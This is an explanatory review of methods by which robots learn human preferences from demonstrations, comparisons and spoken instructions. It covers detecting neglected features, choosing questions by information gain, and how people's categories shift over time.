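3. **Compare it with reference values.** A variance that is large for cup tilt may be normal for distance, so the robot needs to know what to expect for each feature. The researchers simulate demonstrators who attend to every possible combination of features, with β at 80 for the features they attend to and 0 for the rest. They repeatedly draw ten demonstrations and record the variances. This gives two distributions for each feature, one with attention and one without.
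4. **Find the most probable set of neglected features.** The robot multiplies the probabilities of the observed variances under each hypothesis, along with the hypothesis's prior probability.
5. **Ask.** The robot names the features in a fixed sentence, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and requests new demonstrations that take them into account.
6. **Fit one reward to both sets.** The initial and targeted demonstrations share the same weights θ but have different values of β.

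To illustrate step 4, suppose the observed variance in laptop distance is 8 times as probable without attention as with it, and the variance in cup tilt is 20 times as probable with attention as without it. If all hypotheses are equally likely beforehand, the probability is 85 per cent that the person neglected only the laptop, 11 per cent that they neglected neither, and 4 per cent that they neglected both.

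The variances show only that the person may not have been controlling a feature. The language model has already filtered out features that people in general would not care about, and the new demonstrations are supposed to show whether this person cares about the rest. If someone cares about an apple because it is for a still-life drawing, the filter may discard the apple, and the robot will never ask about it. If the laptop is broken and about to be thrown away, the robot will ask about it, and the person can keep ignoring it. But a request to focus on the laptop suggests that it matters, so even an indifferent person might start to avoid it.

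The method can also miss features. Merker and colleagues note that demonstrations may provide little information about a feature that stayed nearly constant, for example if an obstacle was always at the edge of the workspace. A detector that looks for high variance could wrongly classify such a feature as carefully controlled. The same error could occur if someone misjudges the gap beside the laptop by the same amount every time.

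### One reward, two patterns of attention

If the person neglected the laptop at first and concentrated on it afterwards, pooling the two sets would dilute the new information. ASQ therefore assigns a low β to the laptop in the initial set and a high β in the targeted set. For features the robot did not ask about, it does the reverse. The update for each weight is the comparison of averages from maximum-entropy IRL, multiplied by the assumed attention:

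change in θᵢ ∝ n × βᵢ(initial) × (gap in the initial set) + m × βᵢ(targeted) × (gap in the targeted set)

Here n and m are the numbers of demonstrations in the two sets, and each gap is the demonstrated average of feature i minus the model's expected average for that set.

Suppose the person takes the detour in 3 of 10 initial demonstrations, and in 4 of 5 targeted demonstrations given after the robot asks about the laptop. A machine that pools the sets counts 7 detours and 8 short paths, so it infers that the detour is worse by 0.13 and takes the short path. Suppose instead that the high β is 1, the low β is 0, and the machine infers both w and the penalty for the detour, c. The initial set then depends only on c, so c = ln(7/3) = 0.85, and the targeted set depends only on w, so w = ln 4 = 1.39. The machine now infers that the detour is better by w − c = 0.54 and takes it.

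This result depends on what we assume about the person's attention. If the person still minded the extra length while concentrating on the laptop, four detours out of five would imply w = 2.23 instead of 1.39. A machine using 1.39 would then wrongly take the short path in a room where the detour was twice as burdensome.

Because the assumed attention is all or nothing here, neither set shows the person weighing the laptop against the length of the route. The machine can compare the two weights only if it assumes the person was equally reliable in both sets. If the low β were above zero, the sets would retain some information about the trade-off.

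### Results with simulated demonstrators

Merker and colleagues first tested ASQ with a simulated robot arm that carried coffee past a laptop and a person. The simulated demonstrators' true reward depended on the cup's height and tilt and its distance from the laptop and the person. The demonstrators gave 10 initial demonstrations in which they ignored one or two of these features, followed by up to 5 targeted ones. The researchers scored each learned reward by averaging the true reward of the 20 test trajectories it ranked highest, as a share of the range of true rewards across all test trajectories.

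ASQ did better than asking about randomly chosen features no matter which single feature the demonstrator had ignored, and its results came close to those of a version that knew the ignored features in advance. It also did better when the demonstrator had ignored two features, though the size of the advantage varied between pairs. When four irrelevant objects were added to the scene and the language model filtered them out, ASQ matched or beat the random methods in every test.

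Height above the table was an exception to the usual pattern, because the initial reward already scored well when the demonstrator ignored height. Attending to the other three features apparently kept the cup at a suitable height. Asking about a neglected feature is therefore not always necessary, and ASQ's test for neglect does not measure how much the neglect will worsen the reward.

These tests were favourable to the method. The simulated demonstrators chose trajectories using the same formula the robot used to interpret them, and the reference distributions came from demonstrators of the same kind. When the robot asked about a feature, the demonstrators ignored all the others. Merker and colleagues call this a conservative assumption, since a real person would probably pay some attention to the other features and so provide more information. But the assumption also matches the weighting,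 which assigns those features a low β.

### Results with people

The researchers then asked 12 people to teach a real robot arm to carry a mug across a table. Each person taught it under three conditions. In one, the robot only asked for demonstrations. In another, it first carried out the task as it currently understood it, so that the person could look for mistakes. In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about. Under each condition, everyone gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks. The uncertain feature was distance to a person in one task and distance to the laptop in the other.

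The table shows how much the new demonstrations changed the score of the learned reward.

| What the robot did before the demonstrations | How it weighted features | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Only asked | Equally | −0.018 |
| Showed its current behaviour | Equally | −0.016 |
| Named the feature | By assumed attention | +0.021 |
| Named the feature | Equally | −0.017 |

Naming the feature and using the matching weights did significantly better than either alternative (p < 0.001), though the gain was small, at about 2 per cent of the range between the worst and best test trajectories. Almost all of the advantage depended on the weighting. The robot scored 0.039 higher with an explanation than when it only asked, but replacing the matching weights with equal weights lowered the explanation condition's score by 0.038. When the researchers applied the attention weights in all three conditions,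 the explanation condition still did best on average, but the differences were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183).

Merker and colleagues defend the original comparison by arguing that these weights are justified only when the robot has told people what to pay attention to, because otherwise it cannot determine which features they concentrated on in the new demonstrations. This is a reasonable defence of the weights for the targeted set. But the lower weight on the laptop in the initial set comes from variances the robot has already measured, so it could use that weight whatever it asked for next. Allowing this in every condition would show more clearly how much the request itself helps.

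The study also leaves the original ambiguity largely untested. The researchers told everyone that the mug should stay upright, close to the table, and away from electronics and people, and reminded them before each condition. This let them study how an explanation directs attention, but it meant that nobody was supposed to be indifferent to the laptop. The named feature was always the right one, so the study did not test the detector either. The initial demonstrations were the same for everyone, so the robot was not comparing two sets from one person.

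Participants did respond to the question. Judging by the reported counts, they said they had emphasized the named feature in 23 of the 24 tasks with an explanation. They emphasized only other features in 9 of 24 tasks after watching the robot and in 4 of 24 when the robot just asked. The low count when the robot just asked suggests that most people were already trying to attend to everything they had heard about.

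Their demonstrations changed in a less helpful way, becoming more varied from person to person. In the laptop task, the average distance score barely moved, from 0.378 without an explanation to 0.380 with one, but the standard deviation between people rose from 0.062 to 0.137. In the task with a person beside the table, the standard deviation rose from 0.022 to 0.099. Merker and colleagues found that people understood the request in two ways. Some tried to show a safe working distance and ended up closer to the object than before, while others moved as far away as they could.

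This variation shows that naming a feature can leave it unclear what the person should demonstrate about it. Someone who moves the mug as far from the laptop as possible may be exaggerating to make a point. If the robot takes the exaggeration literally, it will overestimate how much they care about the distance. Because the variation was between people, it does not show that attention makes any one person less consistent.

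When the robot named one feature, the other features also varied more between people. In the task about distance to a person, for instance, the standard deviation of laptop distance was 3.36 times as large as when the robot only asked. This fits the assumption that people attend less to everything else, although with 12 participants, one or two unusual sets could make a large difference.

Naming the feature did not make teaching noticeably easier. Average workload on a 100-point scale was 25.6 when the robot named the feature, 28.1 when it only asked, and 28.3 when it showed its behaviour, and the differences were not significant. Five people preferred the explanation, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred a simple request. Some who liked watching said it was easier to correct a path they could see.

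### When attention is partial or features are related

ASQ classifies each feature as attended to or neglected for a whole set of demonstrations. Merker and colleagues acknowledge that attention can change even within a single trajectory. Someone may watch the laptop until the cup starts to tilt and then forget about the laptop.

Economists have run into a similar problem with questionnaires in which people choose between options that differ in price and other attributes. A common model divides people into those who give an attribute some fixed weight and those who ignore it. A 2009 study using this model implied that 90 per cent of people ignored cost. Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues (2013), in *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much*, argue that such models often count people with a low weight as people with none. In three datasets, they let the lower weight take any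 value instead of fixing it at zero. The model fitted better, and for most attributes both groups gave some weight.

Hess and colleagues compared different people, but a detector with only two levels of attention could make a similar mistake with one person's demonstrations. If someone paid only partial attention to the laptop, ASQ would have to treat the initial set as either good evidence about the laptop or almost no evidence. In *Attending to the reasons for attribute non-attendance in choice experiments*, Alemu, Mørkbak and colleagues (2013) asked people why they had ignored an attribute. People gave different reasons, and the researchers concluded that it is inappropriate to give every ignored attribute a weight of zero.

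ASQ also assumes that the variances are independent given which features the person attended to. Merker and colleagues note that features are often correlated. If a vase stands beside the laptop, someone who carefully avoids the laptop will also keep a fairly steady distance from the vase, and the robot may infer that they were attending to both. It would then treat a spurious preference about the vase as well supported.

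The robot can also make the opposite mistake and flag a feature as neglected when it wasn't. In simulations for their later paper, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues found that this mistake made the robot discard what the demonstrations had correctly shown about that feature. The learned reward then started out worse and recovered only as new answers replaced the lost information.

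### Looking for attention in other evidence

If the robot could observe attention separately, it would not have to infer both β and θ from the same movements. Gaze is one possible source of evidence about attention. In *Understanding Teacher Gaze Patterns for Robot Learning*, Saran, Thomaz and colleagues (2019) recorded the gaze of 20 people teaching a robot to pour pasta and place a ladle. In the ladle task, people were told to put the ladle either to the right of a bowl or to the left of a plate, and both instructions led to the same spot between them. They report that gaze can help reveal which object the person had in mind. Adding gaze to Bayesian IRL reduced the loss from acting on the learned reward by 67 per cent when people performed a task with their own hands, and by 54 per cent when they guided the robot's arm.

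In the coffee task, a robot might treat the variation as a sign of inattention if the person watched the cup throughout and never looked at the laptop. Indifference would be more likely if they often looked at the laptop but still let the distance vary. Saran and colleagues did not test this use, and gaze is an imperfect measure of attention because it also depends on how people give the demonstrations. People who guided the arm by hand kept glancing at its gripper. *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* (2025) found that devices which restrict people's movement or view draw their gaze to the controls. A person's gaze could therefore differ between two sets of demonstrations because they used a joystick for one of them.

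Inattention can sometimes leave traces in behaviour. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, simulated drivers who overlook some of the objects on a road. Driving on ice carried no penalty, but there was a 40 per cent chance of slipping sideways, possibly into a traffic cone or parked car. The researchers applied standard inverse reinforcement learning to 100 trajectories from a driver who tended to overlook ice, and allowed the method to fit them by adding rewards for driving on ice. The resulting behaviour was noisier than the driver's, sometimes failed to reach the goal, and mostly used one of two icy patches that the driver had visited about equally.

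Overlooking the ice could be distinguished from wanting to drive on it because ice changes what happens next, and the driver planned as if it would not. Overlooking a laptop is harder to detect. If the laptop affects the person's choices only through the penalty for being near it, someone who overlooks it will act just like someone who doesn't mind being near it. Overlooking a wet patch on the table would be easier to detect, because the person might slip and spill coffee they were plainly trying not to spill.

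Banerjee and colleagues also estimated the attention of 1,000 simulated drivers from 125 trajectories each. They could recover how strongly a driver tended to overlook cones or ice, but did less well with parked cars, because the penalty for hitting one made almost every simulated driver attend to them. In all these tests, the researchers already knew what the drivers wanted, apart from the extra rewards they fitted for comparison. They leave estimating attention and reward together to future work. In separate simulations, *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) inferred both a demonstrator's preference and which parts of the scene they understood, and recovered a preference that a model of reward alone got wrong.

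In the laptop example, the simplest way to get more evidence may be to ask the person. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could name the uncertain feature and ask whether it matters before requesting any demonstrations. Someone who does not care could then say so instead of having to demonstrate indifference. The robot could also ask the person to compare two trajectories, or combine the demonstrations with a spoken instruction, as *Masked IRL* (2025) does.

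## Which further questions best settle what the person meant?

When a machine cannot tell what someone meant, it can request another demonstration, show two paths and ask which is better, or ask in words what matters. Every question takes some of the person's time, so it helps to predict how much the machine will learn from each answer.

### How much is an answer worth?

The standard measure is expected information gain, the amount by which an answer should reduce the machine's uncertainty about the reward weights. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, write it in a form that separates the machine's uncertainty from the person's:

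information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For answers with probabilities p, it is the sum of −p log₂ p, so two equally likely answers give 1 bit. The first term is the machine's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if w were known, because people do not always answer consistently. A good question is therefore one whose answer the machine can't predict but the person can give easily.

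Suppose the machine has narrowed w down to the values it inferred from sets A and B, 2.39 and 1.41, and assigns them equal probability. It asks which path the person would prefer in the new room, where the detour costs 2. If the answers are as noisy as the demonstrations (β = 1), the entropy of the answer, H(answer), is 0.998 bits, and it would still average 0.956 bits if w were known. The question therefore yields only 0.04 bits of information about w. The table compares this result with those for more reliable answers and for a question about the original room.

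| Cost of the detour | β of the answers | Chance of "detour" if w = 2.39 | Chance of "detour" if w = 1.41 | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 60 per cent | 36 per cent | 0.04 bits |
| 2 | 5 | 88 per cent | 5 per cent | 0.58 bits |
| 1 | 1 | 80 per cent | 60 per cent | 0.03 bits |
| 1 | 5 | 99.9 per cent | 89 per cent | 0.06 bits |

With only two routes, a demonstration is a choice between them, so the third row also gives the value of one more demonstration in the original room. A question that people answer no more reliably than they demonstrate is about as useful as another demonstration. Matching the information from one answer at β = 5 would take at least 14 answers at β = 1.

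As with demonstrations, assuming too high a β makes the machine overconfident. If the person says "detour", the probability that w is 2.39 rises from 50 per cent to 63 per cent at β = 1, and to 95 per cent at β = 5.

People may well answer more reliably than they demonstrate, as they did in Ghosal and colleagues' study. But at β = 5, someone with w = 2.39 would still choose the short path in the new room 12 per cent of the time. That is about how often people departed from their usual answers to the controversial kidney questions. Asking again immediately may not help, because the person may remember the first answer and repeat it.

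Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for interrupting the person from each question's information gain, and prove that the machine should stop asking when every remaining question has a negative total. If the penalty is 0.1 bits, the question about the new room is worth asking at β = 5 but not at β = 1. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) instead has the robot ask whenever its uncertainty about the goal exceeds the penalty for interrupting. In the coffee example that uncertainty is 1 bit whatever β is, so a robot using this rule might interrupt for an answer worth 0.04 bits.

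Information gain also counts all information about w equally, whether or not it affects what the machine does. If no detour will ever cost more than 3, finding out whether w is 5 or 8 has no practical value.

### Questions that people can answer

An earlier method, volume removal, favors questions whose possible answers seem equally likely to the machine. Bıyık and colleagues show that this can lead to very poor questions. Suppose a car needs to learn how fast its owner likes to merge, and every speed from 20 to 30 miles an hour seems equally likely. Asking whether the owner prefers 24.9 or 25.1 would split the range in half, but nobody could tell the two apart. They also prove that showing the same path twice is an optimal question under volume removal, since either answer is equally likely, even though the question's information gain is zero.

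Fifteen people tested the two methods on two simulated tasks, and 12 people tested them on a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method for each task, in random order. On all three tasks, people found the questions chosen by information gain easier (p < 0.005). On the simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour learned from those questions (p < 0.05).

According to *Improving through Interaction* (2026), choosing questions by information gain favours pairs of paths that have very different features but score nearly the same under the machine's current best guess. The person may still find it hard to choose between them, so Bıyık and colleagues also let people answer "about equal". In simulations this reduced wrong answers, because people no longer had to choose at random when two paths seemed alike.

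Sometimes no pair of paths in the current room makes a good question. In the table, changing the cost of the detour from 1 to 2 made a reliable answer about ten times as informative. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of change. The system draws several possible sets of reward weights from its current beliefs, plans the best path for each, and selects the pair of paths with the highest information gain. It repeats this in different simulated scenes, for instance with objects on a tabletop rearranged, and asks about the most informative pair overall. In simulations and a user study, it learned rewards more accurately than earlier methods, and users rated it higher. But the person has to judge a scene they are not in, and may want something different once they are in it.

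### Demonstrations first, comparisons afterwards

Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, combined demonstrations and comparisons in a method called DemPref. The machine first applies Bayesian IRL to one or more demonstrations, then shows the person pairs of paths to compare. It updates the resulting probabilities after each answer and uses them to choose the next pair. In one version, the person's own demonstration is a third option, so that at least one option is reasonable.

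In three simulated tasks, one demonstration followed by 10 comparisons worked as well as 20 to 35 comparisons with no demonstration. But when the task was moving a robot arm, which is hard to demonstrate well, starting with three demonstrations gave worse results than starting with one. The poorer demonstrations had led the machine to assign more probability to the wrong weights.

The researchers then asked 15 people to teach a real robot arm to reach a target while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person taught it twice, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They steered the arm with a keyboard, which many found difficult. The robot then performed the task in a slightly different layout. They judged that it did better after the comparisons and said they would rather use that system again (p = 0.0201 for each).

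Palan and colleagues chose these numbers of demonstrations and comparisons because both systems learned about equally well from a simulated person. The difference with real people therefore suggests that their demonstrations were worse than the simulated ones. In several cases, the robot that learned only from demonstrations gave so much weight to avoiding the block that it didn't try to reach the target when the block was closer. More varied demonstrations might have prevented this.

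People did not find the combined system easier (p = 0.297). The computer took about 45 seconds to generate each comparison, and one participant, quoted by the Stanford AI Lab, said that giving demonstrations took less time overall. Another found it hard to work out what the comparisons were about.

In 2021, Bıyık and colleagues added information gain to DemPref and argued that demonstrations should always come first. A demonstration that the machine has no part in choosing provides the same information whenever it arrives, but the machine can ask better questions after seeing one. This reasoning is sound for a single question. For a series, their proof assumes that picking the best next question each time gives the best series, although they acknowledge elsewhere that this isn't guaranteed. In their simulations, putting the demonstration first was consistently but only slightly better.

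When a machine starts with demonstrations, their faults also affect the questions it asks later. If the person neglected the laptop while demonstrating, the machine starts its questions wrongly confident that the laptop hardly matters. To address this, Merker and colleagues, in their October 2026 paper, edit the machine's beliefs before it asks anything. The machine keeps what it learned about features the person attended to, discards what it learned about neglected features, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. Choosing questions by information gain then leads it to ask about the neglected features, where its uncertainty is greatest.

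In simulations, starting from the edited beliefs improved the learned reward by 13.0 per cent on average after five comparisons, relative to starting from the unedited beliefs. In a study with 12 people, editing the beliefs and telling people which feature to focus on each improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for each), and combining them helped more than expected from their separate effects (p = 0.002). Naming the feature also made the questions easier to answer. But the researchers supplied the correct list of neglected features and told everyone what the robot should do, so the study did not test whether the method can find out what someone privately wants.

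Like targeted demonstrations, comparisons that focus on one feature reveal little about how it trades off against others. Suppose the robot asks the person to think only about the laptop when comparing the two coffee paths. Someone with w = 2.39 and someone with w = 1.41 will both almost always pick the detour if they answer reliably, because neither is considering its length. The answer shows that they care about the laptop, but gives almost no information about whether they'd accept a detour with a penalty of 2. The same problem appeared in simulations by Merker and colleagues, where explanations improved the learned reward at first, but it then got worse if the demonstrator had neglected only one feature. They suggest widening the person's focus as the uncertain feature becomes clearer, but have not tested this.

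### Asking in words what matters

A short instruction can tell the robot which features to consider. *Masked IRL*, published in November 2025, pairs each demonstration with an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". The robot describes the scene with 19 numbers, including the positions of its hand, the laptop and a nearby person. A language model reads the instruction and produces a mask that marks each number as relevant or irrelevant.

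During training, the method adds random noise to each irrelevant number and penalizes the reward function if its score changes:

masking loss = average over states of Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) × |r(s with number j changed) − r(s)|

The full training objective adds this penalty, multiplied by a constant, to the usual maximum-entropy loss. If all the demonstrations that avoid the laptop happen to pass close to the person, ordinary IRL might infer that the robot should stay near people. The mask discourages this inference by making the reward insensitive to where the person is. Setting the irrelevant numbers to zero would also discourage it, but a mistake in the mask would then completely remove something that matters.

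Instructions are often incomplete, so the method also uses the demonstrations to interpret the words. If someone says only "Stay away", a language model compares their demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. If the demonstration curves around a laptop, the model can expand the instruction to "Stay away from the laptop".

In simulation, an earlier method that used instructions without masks needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well. On a real robot, with demonstrations by two experts, the paths chosen with the learned reward fell short of the best available paths by 44.8 per cent less than those chosen with the earlier method.

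When instructions were incomplete, the language model's suggestions included the correct interpretation 76.4 per cent of the time. The table shows how well the masks matched the features that mattered.

| Instruction | Share of marked features that mattered | Share of features that mattered and were marked |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 0.531 | 0.910 |
| Expanded by the language model | 0.705 | 0.882 |
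| Clear from the start | 0.789 | 1.000 |

Expanding the instructions removed many irrelevant features but may also have removed a few relevant ones, although the paper reports an improvement on every measure. The reward-learning results for expanded instructions are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers ran the language model five times and trained on its most accurate set of answers, which a robot in someone's home could not identify.

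Inconsistent demonstrations make this kind of interpretation harder. If the person says "Stay away" on Tuesday but takes the shortest path, the language model has no detour to explain. Even a clear instruction doesn't determine w, since people with w = 2.39 and w = 1.41 could both say "Stay away from the laptop". Asking the person to compare paths is a better way to find out how long a detour they would accept.

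Asking the person to explain is better than asking them to compare options for finding out why two sets of demonstrations differ. A comparison shows what the person wants now, but it can't show whether they were in a hurry last Tuesday. If the machine assigns a 50 per cent probability to their having been in a hurry, and the person remembers correctly 95 per cent of the time, asking them directly yields 0.71 bits of information. But people may not know why they acted as they did, and may offer a reason that only sounds plausible.

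### Showing the person what the machine has inferred

People can correct a mistaken inference only if they know about it. *Here's What I've Learned* (2021) distinguishes informative questions, which help the robot learn what the person wants, from revealing ones, which help the person see what the robot has learned. In simulations and user studies, purely informative questions were no better than random ones at showing people what the robot had learned, and purely revealing questions were no better than random ones at helping the robot learn. A method that balanced the two aims achieved both, shifting towards revealing questions as the interaction went on.

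A counterfactual demonstration shows what the machine would have done if one thing in the scene had been different. Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, use these to explain a robot's failures. Suppose a robot that has learned to steer around silver laptops carries the coffee straight past a black one. The method works as follows:

1. The person demonstrates the path they wanted.
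2. The system searches for the smallest change to the scene that would make the robot move as the person did. Here, it finds that the robot would have taken the detour if the laptop had been silver.
3. The system shows the person the failure and the imagined success, and asks whether the laptop's colour should matter.
4. If the person says no, the system makes copies of the demonstration with laptops of other colours and retrains the robot on them.

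One demonstration and one answer can therefore replace separate demonstrations for every colour. The method trains a policy directly, but a system that infers rewards could use the answer to decide which features to ignore.

Peng and colleagues tested the explanations with 20 people on two navigation tasks and one task of moving objects on a table. People identified the cause of a failure more accurately when they saw a counterfactual demonstration than when they saw only the failure (p < 0.001 on every task). In an earlier pilot, five people tried to identify the cause without an explanation, and none did better than chance. This shows that it is hard to guess what a robot has learned, but it doesn't show that people are unaware of what they want.

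A suggestion from the machine might also influence the answer. In some of the tests, the system suggested that a feature was irrelevant when the assigned task made it relevant, for example by proposing a red object when the task was to go to the blue one. People rejected the suggestion 79 per cent of the time. In the other 21 per cent of cases, they may have followed the suggestion or misunderstood the question, and the study could not separate the two. Resisting a suggestion should be easier when the instructions state the goal than when someone has never thought about whether the laptop matters.

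The method needs a list of features that might matter and a way to edit images of the scene. It also assumes that a feature matters for only one of its values or doesn't matter at all, so it could not represent someone who wants the robot to avoid black and silver laptops but not an old white one.

### Choosing the kind of question

These kinds of question resolve different uncertainties and fail in different ways.

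| What the machine asks for | What it can settle | Effort for the person | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another demonstration | Several features at once | Physical work and skill | The person repeats an error or neglects the same feature |
| A choice between two paths | How features trade off | Little per question, but often many questions | Answers change when the choice is close |
| An instruction or reason in words | Which features matter, or why two days differed | A sentence or two | The words are vague, or the reason is a guess |
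| A reaction to what it has inferred | Whether a particular inference is wrong | Watching, then a short answer | The person accepts a suggestion they would not have made |

*INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2022) lets the machine choose between four kinds of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and yes-or-no judgements of a path. The machine finds the most informative question of each kind, then compares them by information gain divided by the logarithm of cost. In the paper's tests, a demonstration cost 20 and a yes-or-no judgement cost 5. Because of the logarithm, a demonstration needed only about 1.9 times as much information as a yes-or-no judgement to be the better choice, despite costing four times as much.

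When all kinds of feedback took the same effort, the machine usually requested one demonstration and then switched to comparisons, much as DemPref does. When the effort differed, it asked for more yes-or-no judgements. On average it learned better than DemPref or methods that used a single kind of feedback. But the simulated teachers never made mistakes. The machine also assumed a β of 20 for every kind, so it ignored the difference in reliability that made one answer in the coffee example worth 14 times as much as another. Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest giving each kind its own β in future work.

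The best kind of feedback also depends on how many questions the person will answer. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* finds that five demonstrations narrow the possible rewards more than five comparisons, corrections or stops. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrow the possible rewards most, since they can rank even paths that nobody would demonstrate. Both results assume error-free feedback, and no kind of feedback removes all the ambiguity if every question concerns the same environment. The paper's method therefore chooses informative environments first, then questions within them that take the person little effort.

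Demonstrations have a further advantage when the machine also needs to learn how to do the task. One method tested in *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) weighs the skill a robot would gain from a demonstration against the information it would gain from asking about a preference, accounting for the cost of each.

Measurements of human effort support replacing some demonstrations with questions, within limits. Merker and colleagues found that physical demand averaged 3.8 out of 100 for comparisons and 31.7 for guiding a robot by hand (p = 0.002), but overall workload did not differ significantly, and the ratings came from two separate groups of people. For assistive robots, *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) found that describing preferences in ordinary language was much less work than comparing every pair of settings, which took 153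 comparisons. But a system that chose its comparisons by information gain would need far fewer.

The timing of questions also matters. *EgoAsk* (2026) compared a household robot that asked questions during teaching, one that asked them at the end, and teaching led entirely by the person. People had to keep track of gaps in the robot's knowledge less when it asked questions, whether during teaching or afterwards. Questions during teaching felt more disruptive than questions afterwards (average ratings of 3.20 and 2.28, p = 0.046 in an exploratory test), but waiting meant people had to recall more of the context. For someone whose demonstrations differ between days, asking at the end of each session, while they still remember whether they were in a hurry, may be a reasonable compromise.

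Language models do not yet judge well by themselves when to ask and when to act alone. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) tested whether models would ask for help less often as the stated cost of a question rose from 1 to 10. The best policy was to ask when the cost was below about 5.3 and act alone when it was higher. One model, Qwen, asked every time at every cost. Another, Cosmos, asked between 11 and 89 per cent of the time depending on the prompt's wording, but did not adjust to the cost. After receiving one answer, four of the models reached an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.81, although the highest scores partly reflect an unusually accommodating answerer.

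## What if the person's own concept is unsettled or differs from the machine's?

If someone hasn't decided what "too close" means, asking them whether the cup passed too close to the laptop settles little. They may sincerely answer no on Monday and yes on Tuesday about the same pass. A different problem arises when the person knows what they want but has a different picture of the scene from the one the machine uses. For example, they may believe that a lamp blocks the detour when the arm could pass behind it. The machine will then misread their demonstrations, even if they are consistent.

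### People revise their own categories

Someone sorting web pages into "about travel" and "not about travel" may begin with only a rough idea of the category, and then have to decide whether a page that sells luggage counts. *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) uses the term "concept evolution" for the way a person's idea of a category changes as they see more cases.

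*Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016) describes a study in which nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, the experts gave the same label both times to 81.7 per cent of the pages, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so a typical expert changed the labels of about 37 pages.

Random slips could explain some of these changes, so the researchers also used a chi-square test of symmetry to check whether the changes leaned in one direction. If the category stays the same and the person only slips occasionally, about as many pages should move from "no" to "yes" as from "yes" to "no". With 37 changes and two categories, a split of 20 and 17 gives a test statistic of 0.24, well below the usual significance threshold of 3.84, while a split of 25 and 12 gives 4.57. For six of the nine experts, the changes leaned significantly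 in one direction.

This is better evidence of a real shift than the kidney study's comparison of models from different sessions, because unchanging noise would rarely produce a lopsided pattern. But a lopsided pattern doesn't prove that the experts had refined their ideas, since a stricter mood would also produce one. The test can also miss real shifts, because an expert who became stricter about luggage and equally more lenient about airlines would show no imbalance.

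Later work on text suggests that 81.7 per cent is not unusually low. In *Consistency is Key* (2025), annotators gave inconsistent responses around 25 per cent of the time across four language tasks. Doctors may also apply different criteria to the same patient at different times, sometimes without realizing it, according to *IWML Lecture 5*, the University of Cambridge's notes on interactive machine learning.

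Concept evolution differs from concept drift, in which the data change but the person's idea may not. The University of Cambridge notes give the example of a news recommender, where someone's idea of an interesting story stays the same while the news changes. Many remedies for drift discard old data or give them less weight. Discarding the web-page experts' old labels would remove about 163 they still agreed with to get rid of 37. A changed goal is different from both, because a person who hurried on Tuesday may still think Monday's careful route was right for Monday.

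### Grouping cases while labelling them

In ordinary labelling, the person presses "yes" or "no" and the item disappears. If they change their mind at page 150 about how to label luggage pages, the ones they have already labelled keep their old labels. To address this, Kulesza and colleagues propose structured labelling, which keeps earlier decisions visible. The person sorts items into broad categories such as "yes", "no" and "could be", and creates named groups within each category.

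In Amershi's example, someone deciding which pictures show a cat makes groups for lions and cat posters. If they later decide that posters don't count, they can relabel every poster at once by dragging the group into "no". They can also merge or split groups.

An assisted version of structured labeling recommends a group for each new item. *Structured labeling to facilitate concept evolution in machine learning*, a patent on the technique, describes methods that measure how similar the item is to those already sorted. One method compares the words on two pages and gives more weight to words that are rare elsewhere. The system can also suggest a description for a group from the search terms associated with its contents.

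In a controlled laboratory study, Kulesza and colleagues found that people labelled more consistently with structured labelling than with traditional labelling. Amershi adds that they also revised their labels more often and preferred the new tool. The differences in consistency and revisions were both significant (p < 0.04). The increase in revisions suggests that the tool did more than encourage people to stick to their first answers by showing them their past decisions. That effect alone should have led to fewer revisions.

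Grouping and naming cases takes more work than pressing a button. *Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) divides that work among many paid labellers, whose disagreements show which items are ambiguous. The labellers sort those items into groups, and the owner of the data decides afterwards which groups belong in the category. This produces good labels without detailed guidelines, but it costs more money. For one person, the equivalent of a disagreement would be an item they labelled differently on two days.

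### Sorting one's own demonstrations

These experiments concern labels, but a similar procedure could work for demonstrations:

1. The robot replays the person's demonstrations, or draws each path on a picture of the table.
2. The person sorts them into "fine", "too close" and "not sure", and makes named groups such as "full cup" or "in a hurry".
3. For each further demonstration, the robot suggests a group with similar features.
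4. When the person changes their mind, they move or split a group, and the robot infers the reward again.

Suppose a person judges ten passes, at 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 centimetres from the laptop. On Monday they call anything under 18 centimetres too close, and on Tuesday anything under 28. Only their answers for the passes at 20 and 25 centimetres change, so the two days match for 80 per cent of the passes, about as often as the web-page experts agreed with themselves. A machine that pools the answers will put the boundary at about 22.5 centimetres and treat the person as unreliable near it, even though they followed an exact rule each day.

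Grouping could show where the extra ten centimetres came from. Perhaps the person saw a full cup pass at 20 centimetres on Tuesday and realized they want more room when the cup is full. They could then split the passes into "full cup" and "half-empty cup", with a separate boundary for each. From the group names, the robot's designer would also learn that the reward function needs a feature for how full the cup is.

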